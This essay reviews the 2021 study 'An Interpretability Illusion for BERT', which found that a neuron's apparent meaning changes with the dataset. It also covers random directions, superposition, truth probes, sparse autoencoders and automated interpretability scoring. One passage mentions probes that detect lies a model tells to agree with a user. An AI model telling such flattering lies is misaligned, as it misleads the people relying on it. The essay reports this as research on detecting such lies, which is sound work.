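# "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT": how the meaning read into a neuron depends on the dataset

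## The annotation study: one neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce, Ann Yuan and four colleagues at Google Research, examines one of the most common methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A researcher runs a large collection of text through a network, finds the sentences that activate a single unit most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If they are all about music, the unit presumably has something to do with music.

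Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, with four text collections instead of one. A neuron usually seemed to have a clear meaning within a single collection, but its apparent meaning differed between collections. They called this an *interpretability illusion*, a consistent pattern that seems to show a neuron's meaning but changes with the dataset.

### BERT and its [CLS] vector

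BERT turns text into lists of numbers that other programs can use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, using two exercises. In one, they picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, they gave the network two passages and had it judge whether the second followed the first in the source, which was true half the time. To use BERT for a particular task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, someone could then add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network, which means training it a little further on examples of that task.

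BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, has 12 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. Every input begins with an extra token, [CLS], which doesn't correspond to any word in the text. Its final-layer vector represents the whole input, and a classifier built on BERT uses that vector to make its prediction.

The 2021 study is about this one vector. A *neuron*, in its usage, is one of the 768 coordinates of the final-layer [CLS] vector, and the neuron's *activation* on a sentence is the number in that coordinate. (Other researchers often reserve the word for units inside a layer.) It helps to picture each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector $v$ in that space, and the *projection score* of a sentence $s$ on the direction is the dot product

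$$h(s)\cdot v=\sum_{i=1}^{768}h_i(s)\,v_i$$

where $h(s)$ is the sentence's [CLS] vector. If $v$ has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, the sum leaves only that coordinate, so a neuron is just a direction that happens to point along an axis. Any procedure for reading a neuron therefore works unchanged on any other direction, which becomes important below.

### Reading a unit from its strongest examples

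The method came to language from image networks, where a person can take in the examples at a glance. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed the nine strongest responses for each unit in a random selection, along with reconstructions of the parts of the pictures that had activated it. The nine image patches for one unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

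Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the method as a formula. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's vector of activations on the image $x$, and $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$, the researcher inspects images at or near

$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\;\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$$

The pool of images to search, $\mathcal{I}$, is easy to overlook. Szegedy and colleagues filled it with held-out images from the same distribution as the training data. The formula can only return images from this pool, and it always returns something, even if the unit responds weakly to every image in it. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis covers one subset of the possible inputs and "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain."

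A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues turned this inspection into a measurement in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They showed paid online workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a unit. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. The unit's precision was the share of images that fit, and around 60 percent of the units in each layer scored above 75 percent. To catch careless workers, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores, which the workers had to mark as misfits. The BERT annotation follows much the same plan, with sentences instead of images.

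Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, had already applied the practice to text. They took networks trained for translation or classification and retrieved, for each unit, the training sentences with the highest average activation. One unit's sentences were full of "law" and "legal"; another's were full of "should", "would" and "not". They then cut the top sentences into phrases, words and parts of words, repeated each fragment until it was as long as an average sentence, and fed the result back in to see how strongly the unit responded. This is a decent test of whether a fragment activates the unit by itself. But all the fragments came from that network's own training set, so the method could not identify a meaning that only some other kind of text would bring out.

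Researchers knew before 2021 that a unit can have more than one meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes hidden units in an image network that tend to respond to a variety of concepts. Such units are usually called *polysemantic*. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a short history of the idea, including a count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. The online article *Feature Visualization* warns that computer-generated images that maximize a unit's activation may show only one "facet" of what the unit represents. It suggests that real examples offer more diversity, since someone looking through a dataset can find many different things that activate the unit, but this diversity is limited by how diverse the dataset is.

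### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with neuron 221. In a collection of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, the sentences that activate it most are questions about what a particular song means. In a question-answering dataset made from Wikipedia, they open with a date. In BookCorpus, a collection of books that includes a lot of fiction, they describe characters handling objects.

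Someone who saw only the Quora questions would label the neuron "asks about the meaning of a song" and feel fairly confident. Testing the label on new Quora questions would probably support it, because song questions would again activate the neuron most strongly. The label fails on text from a different dataset, and the Quora examples give no sign of this.

The top examples from each dataset, viewed alone, suggest that the neuron has a single, clear meaning. This differs from a polysemantic unit whose top examples are visibly mixed, where the reader can see that one label isn't enough.

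*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) had already checked an interpretation on a second dataset. It took a unit labeled as an airplane detector and tested whether the unit also picked out airplanes in other images. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead interpreted each neuron from scratch on every dataset, using its top examples. This approach can find meanings that nobody had thought to test for.

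### How the annotation worked

One striking neuron could be a lucky find, so the study also has a blind annotation experiment. It went as follows.

1. The researchers assembled 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora Question Pairs, QNLI (the Wikipedia question-answering set), Wikipedia text, and BookCorpus.
2. They ran every sentence through BERT-base uncased, a version that ignores capital letters, and kept the final-layer [CLS] vector. They did no fine-tuning.
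3. For a given neuron, they ranked the sentences of a dataset by projection score and took the ten highest. These are the neuron's top-activating sentences in that dataset.
4. They did the same for directions picked at random, and they also made up sets of ten sentences picked at random, with no ranking at all.
5. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. They looked for a *pattern*, meaning any property of content, wording or form that the sentences shared, and for how many of the ten it covered.

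The four datasets average about 156,000 sentences each, so a set of ten top sentences is less than one in ten thousand. A neuron could behave in some regular way over most of a dataset and still have ten unrepresentative sentences at the very top. This is a fair objection to the study as a survey of what BERT's neurons do. It matters less if the study is meant to test the practice of interpreting neurons from a handful of top examples, because that practice has the same weakness.

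The lack of fine-tuning is more awkward, because the neurons studied here belong to the [CLS] vector. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning, since it was trained to predict whether one passage follows another. I would not treat the exact percentages below as a guide to other layers or to fine-tuned models.

 The vector does sort sentences by something, though, as the annotators' judgments make plain.

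### What the annotators saw

| Ten sentences taken from | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences covered by a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| the top of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| the dataset at random | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The gap between 80 and 14 percent shows that the sentences activating a neuron most strongly do tend to share something. The annotators did not know which sets were which, so their expectations cannot explain the gap. The illusion arises when a reader assumes that the neuron encodes what these sentences share.

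The bottom row still shows a problem for anyone who interprets neurons alone and without a control group. A single annotator would report a pattern in 33 percent of the sets of random sentences, counting the cases where both annotators saw a pattern plus half of the disagreements. Some of those patterns may be real, since ten random sentences from Quora would all be questions. People also differ in how readily they see a pattern.

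Coverage separates the conditions much less well. Patterns found among the ten sentences that most activated a neuron covered 6.80 of them on average, compared with 5.05 for patterns found among ten random sentences. The average neuron pattern in BERT would have fallen short of the 75 percent standard that Zhou and colleagues used for image units, although the comparison is rough because each set had only ten sentences and the task was different.

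Across the datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The average would be close to one if neurons kept their meanings from one dataset to the next, so neuron 221 is an example of a broader tendency.

### Random directions did as well as neurons

The middle row of the table answers an older question about whether the individual axes of a network's activation space are special. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) laid out two possibilities. Interpretable concepts may appear in most directions, in which case finding one on a unit's axis is no evidence that the unit matters. Alternatively, such concepts may be rare among directions, and training may align them with the units.

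Both annotators saw patterns in 80 percent of the sentence sets for BERT neurons and 82 percent of those for random directions, and the patterns covered practically the same number of sentences. A researcher who finds that a BERT neuron's top sentences share a theme has therefore learned very little about that neuron, because an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates would probably have produced a theme as well.

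Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same thing for image networks. Using handwritten digits and photographs, they compared groups of images that maximize single units with groups that maximize random directions, and both kinds looked meaningful. But they judged the groups by eye, without using blind annotators or reporting counts.

Bau and colleagues did count, and got the opposite result. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions carrying that label. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards performs exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a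 detector fell by 80 percent.

Part of the disagreement may be real, since an image classifier and BERT's [CLS] vector are very different, but the studies also used different tests. Bau and colleagues gave a unit credit only for concepts on a fixed list, and they point out that a unit matching a recognizable concept missing from the list scores badly. The BERT annotators could describe any pattern. That test is much easier to pass, and a rotated unit that fails the list might well pass it. We would need to run both tests on both networks to tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

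Some directions could still have a stable meaning despite the BERT result. If there are only a few, a sample of a few dozen random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would almost surely miss them. Later researchers looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a set of directions from the activations.

### How many neurons the result rests on

The study reports annotating 25 neurons. Its results table lists 5, 8, 6 and 6 neuron sets for the four datasets, also 25 in total, but judging every neuron on all four datasets would have taken 100 sets. The table does not show how many neurons the annotators judged on all four datasets. If the table is complete, the number is at most five, because one dataset has only five neuron sets.

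The table may be incomplete. Two judgments for every set in it would make 174, but a separate tally for the six annotators adds up to 204. The extra 30 judgments could come from 15 more sets. Even if all 15 were for neurons, there would be 40 neuron sets, enough to cover ten neurons on four datasets.

This affects some of the study's claims more than others, but the contrast with random sentences is safe. At two per set, the 174 judgments imply 87 sets. Of these, 62 are not neuron sets, and the published percentages fit only one split of them, with 33 for random directions and 29 for random sentences. Both annotators therefore saw a pattern in 20 of 25 neuron sets and in 4 of 29 random-sentence sets, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

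The similar rates for neurons (20 of 25, or 80 percent) and random directions (27 of 33, or 82 percent) come from small samples. The study could have missed a true difference of around 20 percentage points in either direction, including a modest advantage for the neurons, though a collapse like the one in AlexNet would have been obvious.

The average of 2.5 patterns per neuron is the figure most open to doubt, because it depends on comparing the same neuron across datasets, and the table shows that at most a few neurons can have a full set of comparisons. Neuron 221 is enough to establish that the illusion happens, but the annotation can only suggest how many of the other 767 neurons behave like it.

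## Measurements of BERT's geometry: why the meanings change

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gives three reasons why a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. The datasets lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, similar sentences lie close together within a region, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. A small example with invented numbers shows how the first two work together.

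### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two neurons, so every sentence is a point on a plane. One dataset contains questions and the other contains sentences from novels. The points in each dataset form three tight clusters, each with its own topic.

| Cluster | Dataset | Position | Score on the first neuron | Score on the direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Questions | (3, 4) | 3 | 5.0 |
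| Taxes | Questions | (1, 5) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Football | Questions | (0, 3) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Storms | Novels | (3, −4) | 3 | −1.4 |
| Greetings | Novels | (1, −2) | 1 | −1.0 |
| Duels | Novels | (−1, −5) | −1 | −4.6 |

The questions that activate the first neuron most are about cooking, and the novel sentences that activate it most are about storms. Both clusters score 3, so you can't tell from the activations that their content differs. The two topics are unrelated, and each dataset's top sentences come from whichever of its clusters lies farthest to the right.

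The top sentences along an arbitrary direction also depend on the dataset. Along (0.6, 0.8), cooking still comes first among the questions, but greetings come first among the sentences from novels. This is how random directions can look as meaningful as neurons, as they did to the annotators. In the last column, every question scores higher than every sentence from the novels, so a researcher who pooled the two datasets would see only cooking at the top and miss the greetings.

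### Do the datasets occupy separate regions?

Bolukbasi and colleagues first mapped their sentence vectors with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three and is designed to keep nearby points together. The four datasets formed distinct clusters. However, Coenen and Pearce, who also worked on the BERT study, warn in *Understanding UMAP* that cluster sizes in such maps mean nothing, that distances between clusters may mean nothing, and that random noise can produce clusters.

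The stronger test is a linear classifier, which separates groups with flat boundaries in the original 768 dimensions. It identified a sentence's dataset from the sentence's vector with high accuracy. But a classifier can succeed with only one informative direction, so the datasets could still overlap along most neurons.

For every neuron and every pair of datasets, the researchers compared the range of the ten highest activations in each dataset. The two ranges overlapped in 38 percent of cases. In these cases, as in the example of cooking and storms, different content can produce the same activation. In the other 62 percent, all ten top sentences from one dataset scored higher than all ten from the other. The neuron might then respond most strongly to a single concept that hardly occurs in the lower-scoring dataset. That dataset's top sentences would show only what activates the neuron moderately.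 A researcher with only that dataset would still be misled, but the neuron would not necessarily respond at full strength to two different concepts.

Earlier work had found evidence that BERT groups text by its source. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 10,000 sentences from film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged BERT's final-layer vectors over all the tokens in each sentence, instead of using [CLS], and sorted the averages into five clusters with an algorithm that had no access to the sources. When they labeled each cluster with its most common source, the label was right for 87.66 percent of the sentences. Averages of word2vec vectors, which are older and ignore context, reached 53.65 percent.

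Some of the mistakes were sensible, such as placing the subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" in the Koran cluster. BERT seems to group sentences by content and style, and datasets separate because their content and style differ.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more frequent, wherever in the space one starts.
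- A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local concept* exists only as a cluster. Its sentences lie together, but no direction leads steadily toward more of them.

The researchers looked for global and dataset-level concepts by counting tokens, because they expected a concept to change how often certain words appear. They chose the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each of the four datasets. For each neuron, they divided a dataset's sentences into five equal bands by activation, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each token appeared in each band. A neuron-token pair was *monotonic* if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. For example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer in the Quora questions as neuron 275's activation increases.

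Depending on the dataset, between 22.7 and 29.6 percent of pairs were monotonic. Only 1.9 percent were monotonic in all four.

That last figure looks like chance at first. Five different counts can come in $5!=120$ orders, and two of these are monotonic, so a random order passes with probability 2/120, or 1.7 percent. But this is the baseline for one dataset. If all orders were equally likely and the four datasets were independent, the probability of passing in all of them would be

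$$\left(\frac{2}{5!}\right)^4=\left(\frac{1}{60}\right)^4\approx 0.00000008$$

There are 768 × 915 = 702,720 neuron-token pairs, so chance would produce about 0.05 of a pair. The study found roughly 13,000.

Assuming that all orders are equally likely sets the baseline too low, since far more than 1.7 percent of pairs passed in each individual dataset. Multiplying the four observed rates, which still assumes independence, gives a higher baseline of 0.5 percent. The actual figure is almost four times as high. Differences in noise could explain even this gap. Counts of common tokens are less noisy than counts of rare ones, so common tokens would pass more easily in every dataset, even if the trends in different datasets were unrelated.

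Noise can't easily explain why the trends agree in direction, though. Four unrelated trends would all rise or all fall only one time in eight. In the study, this happened for about 84 percent of the pairs that passed on all four datasets (1.6 of the 1.9 percent). Some directions in BERT's space therefore have a consistent relationship with certain words across the datasets.

These relationships may be less interesting than the word "concept" suggests. The quotation mark changed monotonically along 125 neurons, more than any other token, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". Apart from "god", the top twenty are nearly all grammatical words, which suggest tense, person or the form of a sentence more than its topic. Since the test used counts, the counts of many common words could also change along a neuron that tracked sentence length.

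The 1.9 percent doesn't measure how many concepts are global, either. A token with 100 occurrences averages 20 per band, and random variation of four or five in each band can easily break a real trend. The test also covered only the directions of the 768 neurons, so a global concept whose direction runs at an angle to all of them could still fail.

### Clusters at the end of a direction

The second cause, which the study calls local semantic coherence, makes the top sentences look alike. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction tends to fall in some cluster.

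To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked whether a direction's top sentences were about as close to one another as they were to their nearest neighbors. They took the dot products between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbors in the dataset, then the dot products between the top sentences themselves. They made a histogram of each set, with bars of height $x_i$ in the first and $y_i$ in the second, and calculated a *locality score* by dividing the area the histograms share by the area they cover together:

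$$L=\frac{\sum_i\min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i\max(x_i,y_i)}$$

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Top sentences from one tight cluster should score high.

On a scale from 0 to 1, directions in which annotators had found a pattern averaged 0.026, and the others averaged 0.010. Both averages are very small, but a gap this large would be very unlikely without a real difference (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in every dataset, though the difference missed the usual 0.05 threshold in the two datasets taken from Wikipedia (p = 0.090 and 0.064).

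This test can't support Bolukbasi and colleagues' conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. Annotators find patterns in similar sentences, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so these sentences would get a higher locality score whatever had brought them to the top. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the score doesn't distinguish local concepts from global ones, but add that if a direction's meaning changes between datasets, the source can't be a global concept. However, a direction could align with two global concepts, one common on Quora and the other common in novels, and its apparent meaning would change in the same way.

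Raw dot products are also risky because a few large coordinates can dominate them. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that removing five dimensions made the vectors of several language models spread out much more evenly. The risk is probably smaller here, since most activations in BERT's final [CLS] vector fall between −1 and 1.

### Are the top sentences just outliers?

Top-activating sentences are extreme by definition, so the clusters may be specific to the edge of the space. The researchers checked this for Quora and found that one question, about the meaning of "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons. Someone interpreting those neurons one at a time could easily have concluded that many of them were about song lyrics.

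That question and the next two most frequent also had the three largest average distances from the other Quora sentences. The most distant 1 percent of sentences, about 1,600 questions, accounted for 48 percent of all top activations. Much of what a reader learns about BERT's neurons from Quora therefore comes from a small, unusual set of questions.

The outliers do not account for the whole illusion. The neurons' top-ten lists have 7,680 places and contain 4,551 different sentences, most of which appear only once or twice. Bolukbasi and colleagues also say that the illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 1 percent of sentences, or the most distant 10 percent. They report this check only for Quora and give no annotation figures for the reduced datasets.

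### Annotators differ

The third cause is the human tendency to find patterns. The six annotators each judged between 24 and 52 sets of sentences, and a set could have several patterns. They averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. Some of this spread may come from the mix of sets each person received, but a nearly threefold difference is large.

The rules were also lenient, since a pattern needed to appear in only three of the ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set of sentences came from, though not how the researchers had selected the set. An annotator who knows that the sentences come from novels may describe them as "characters talking", but might describe similar sentences from Wikipedia by their subject. This could inflate the number of distinct patterns per neuron.

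### Why these neurons may not be special

The finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons depends on which neurons the study used. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes *privileged* if something about the network distinguishes them from other directions. Inside its MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, a transformer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate on its own. This makes features more likely to line up with those coordinates, but doesn't guarantee it.

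The residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and writes to, has no such function. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would change its coordinates without changing the network's behavior, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

The neurons in the 2021 study are coordinates of a layer's output, so they are much closer to the second case, and it would not be surprising if they did no better than random directions. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as a warning about "Transformer MLP neurons", which it didn't examine, so it does not show whether the illusion is as strong for those neurons. There is also little evidence on other layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there, but they give no numbers.

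In practice, a few output coordinates are special. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two in BERT-base uncased, numbers 308 and 381, with unusually large scaling weights. Disabling both throughout the network raised its loss at predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two ordinary coordinates raised it only to 2.31. A random sample of 25 neurons has about a 6 percent chance of including either one, so the annotation study could easily have missed them. In any case, a coordinate can be essential to the network without representing anything a person would recognize.

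Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of such outliers in a newer transformer. The outliers persisted after the researchers changed the network's normalization step to treat all directions alike. They still suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

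### Polysemanticity as another explanation

Later researchers often describe the 2021 result in other terms. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute it to "subtle polysemanticity". *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) calls the study's units "more polysemantic general neurons".

As a description, this is hard to dispute, since neuron 221 does respond to unrelated things. But the label doesn't explain why. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. If $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j(s)$ is how strongly sentence $s$ has that feature, the score on any direction $v$ is approximately

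$$h(s)\cdot v\approx\sum_j a_j(s)\,(f_j\cdot v)$$

If BERT stores features in superposition, each neuron overlaps a little with many features. The sentences that activate a neuron most in a dataset will be those with the features that are strong in that dataset and overlap most with the neuron. In another dataset, those sentences can share a different feature. The same is true of a random direction, so superposition predicts the main results of the annotation study about as well as the geometric account.

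The two accounts are partly compatible. Superposition can produce clusters, because sentences that share strong features will lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves say that the directions they annotated probably align with multiple concepts. The accounts differ on whether better directions exist. If superposition is right, each feature has a fixed direction that keeps its meaning in every dataset, and the illusion comes from examining the wrong directions. But if many concepts are local or dataset-level, the illusion will remain whichever directions are examined.

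A good test would be to find a direction for a concept using some datasets and then try it on a dataset not used to find it. Researchers have done this in newer models with directions that separate true from false, or correct from incorrect, using *probes*, simple classifiers trained on activations. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to recognize a model's correct answers on seven question sets. Most of the directions had little in common, and a probe trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh. The activations also clustered mainly by task, much as BERT's sentences cluster by dataset.

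Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got a more mixed result. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the other four, but were close to chance on lies a model told in order to agree with a user. A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general directions exist alongside specific ones, even where probes fail to transfer between datasets.

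The joint probe is weaker evidence than the transfer among the five kinds of truth. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. A sum of dataset-level directions can therefore perform like a global direction on the datasets used to build it, and only a test on a new dataset would distinguish the two.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models the regions directly. It divides the activations of two language models into thousands of regions, each with a center and a few local directions of variation. Some tests altered a model's activations to change its answer about a city's continent, country or language. In these, the centers alone did as well as the full method and better than sparse autoencoders, which use one set of directions for the whole space. On a multiple-choice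 task, however, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent without the local directions. Location therefore appears to carry some, but not all, of the information these models use.

Shafran and colleagues also judged 96 percent of their decomposition interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29 percent for the sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less convincing because they evaluated the two methods differently. For the local part of their own method, people compared an activation's neighbors with a contrasting set of examples. For the autoencoders, a language model checked whether existing descriptions of the features, based on each feature's top-activating examples, fitted the context. If such descriptions fail on new text, as they did for BERT's neurons, a feature with a stable meaning could still count as uninterpretable.

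## After 2021: reading neurons and sparse autoencoder features from text

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) published *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* in the same month that *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* appeared, and described BERT's neurons much more hopefully. They gave BERT fill-in-the-blank questions about facts and identified "knowledge neurons" that seemed to express each fact, such as Baku being the capital of Azerbaijan. A forum post recommending the paper, which had the same title, soon drew a comment comparing the two results. Together, they raise the question of how a few neurons can stand for one fact if a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset.

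The commenter saw no direct contradiction and ranked four possible explanations. The most plausible was that knowledge neurons are more specialized than average and keep their meaning everywhere. The other three were the choice of dataset, the method used to find the neurons, and the choice of layer.

The dataset explanation looks stronger than its second place suggests. A skeptic in the same discussion noted that the example prompts for the Azerbaijan neuron all mentioned both Azerbaijan and Baku, and the most activating ones also contained the word "capital". Such a narrow set of prompts can't show how the neuron responds to other text, such as song lyrics. The layer matters too, because knowledge neurons are in BERT's MLP layers, where there is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful than in the output vector that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

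*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues more directly that some neurons may avoid the illusion. It examines "next-token neurons" in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. The output weights of such a neuron line up with the vector for one token, so activating the neuron makes that token more likely to come next. Because this evidence about the neuron's role comes from the weights, it doesn't depend on example text.

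The argument also relies on the variety of the prompts, which came from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each of 50 sets of top-activating prompts drew on at least two of these sources, and 36 drew on four or more. This is decent evidence against a pattern that exists in only one source. But pooling can also hide meanings, as it hid the greetings in the toy example. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

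### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the reason that neurons mix concepts, a researcher could look for better directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this at the AI company Anthropic, using a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector of neuron activations, $x$, as a sum of learned directions:

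$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. The autoencoder calculates the activation with a second learned vector, $e_i$, and a learned offset, $c_i$:

$$f_i(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;e_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\bigr)$$

Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten vector. The first term rewards accuracy. The second makes activity costly, so most features are at zero on any given input. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

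Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines which text activates the feature, and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Apart from the offset and the cutoff at zero, the activation is the same kind of dot product as the projection score in the BERT study. Someone who interprets a feature from its top examples can be misled in the same way.

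### Looking below the top examples

Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning in their top examples but have several at lower activations. They therefore divided each neuron's or feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from each. One of the researchers interpreted each neuron or feature without knowing which it was, and scored how well the text from each interval fitted the interpretation. The total score, out of 14, also reflected confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and whether the effects on the model's next-token predictions made sense.

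The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis, while the median feature interval scored 12. The sample was small (412 intervals from 162 features and neurons), but the gap is large. This result doesn't conflict with the patterns that annotators found in BERT, because those annotators saw only top sentences and applied a much looser standard.

A feature for Arabic script shows why the lower intervals matter. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 percent at high activations but only 25 percent where the feature was barely active.

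But all of this text came from the Pile. Sampling the full range keeps a reader from relying on unrepresentative extremes, but it can't show how a feature responds to text that isn't in the Pile. Bricken and colleagues say that a good description should hold on a diverse dataset, possibly including synthetic text written to test it.

### Two ways to depend on a dataset

The choice of text affects only the description of a neuron, but for a sparse autoencoder it also affects which features exist, because the autoencoder learns its directions from activations on some body of text.

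An experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, shows how much this second choice can matter. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the same layer, one using the Pile and the other using real conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens. Each was better at reconstructing the model's activations on the kind of text it was trained on. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the activations and the Pile-trained one for 75 percent. On the Pile, the figures were 74 percent for the chat-trained autoencoder and 81 percent for the Pile-trained one.

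The researchers then tried to reconstruct a known direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, from a few features of each autoencoder. It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to reconstruct the direction better than a single feature from the autoencoder trained on chat data. This is probably because harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by using one for them. The researchers also trained autoencoders on the model without chat training, and found that the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

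This result comes from only one small model, with one autoencoder per dataset. It also differs from the neuron 221 case, because no feature changes its meaning here. A researcher who finds no clear refusal feature in an autoencoder trained on general text could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent refusal.

### Do the features describe the model or the data?

Bricken and colleagues asked whether their features described the model or only the text. Activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an autoencoder could find patterns that were already in the text. As a control, they randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the distribution of weights but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model.

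Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations for these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

On automated scores, however, the shuffled model's features had a higher median than the trained model's. Researchers often use automated scoring because nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand. In the method used here, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, a language model reads text that activates a unit and writes a description. A language model then uses only the description to predict the unit's activations on other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

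This is because a description such as "fires on the word 'file'" is easy to write and almost perfectly accurate. The shuffled model had more single-token features than the trained model, and they were more consistent. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about the same as ordinary neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this much more broadly. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first was the network before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

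For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions and then judged whether tokens in other text were marked correctly. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest model.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, which shows that they depend on tokens having consistent input vectors. A random network still gives the word "file" the same starting vector each time, and this consistency seems to be enough for an autoencoder to find features that a language model can describe.

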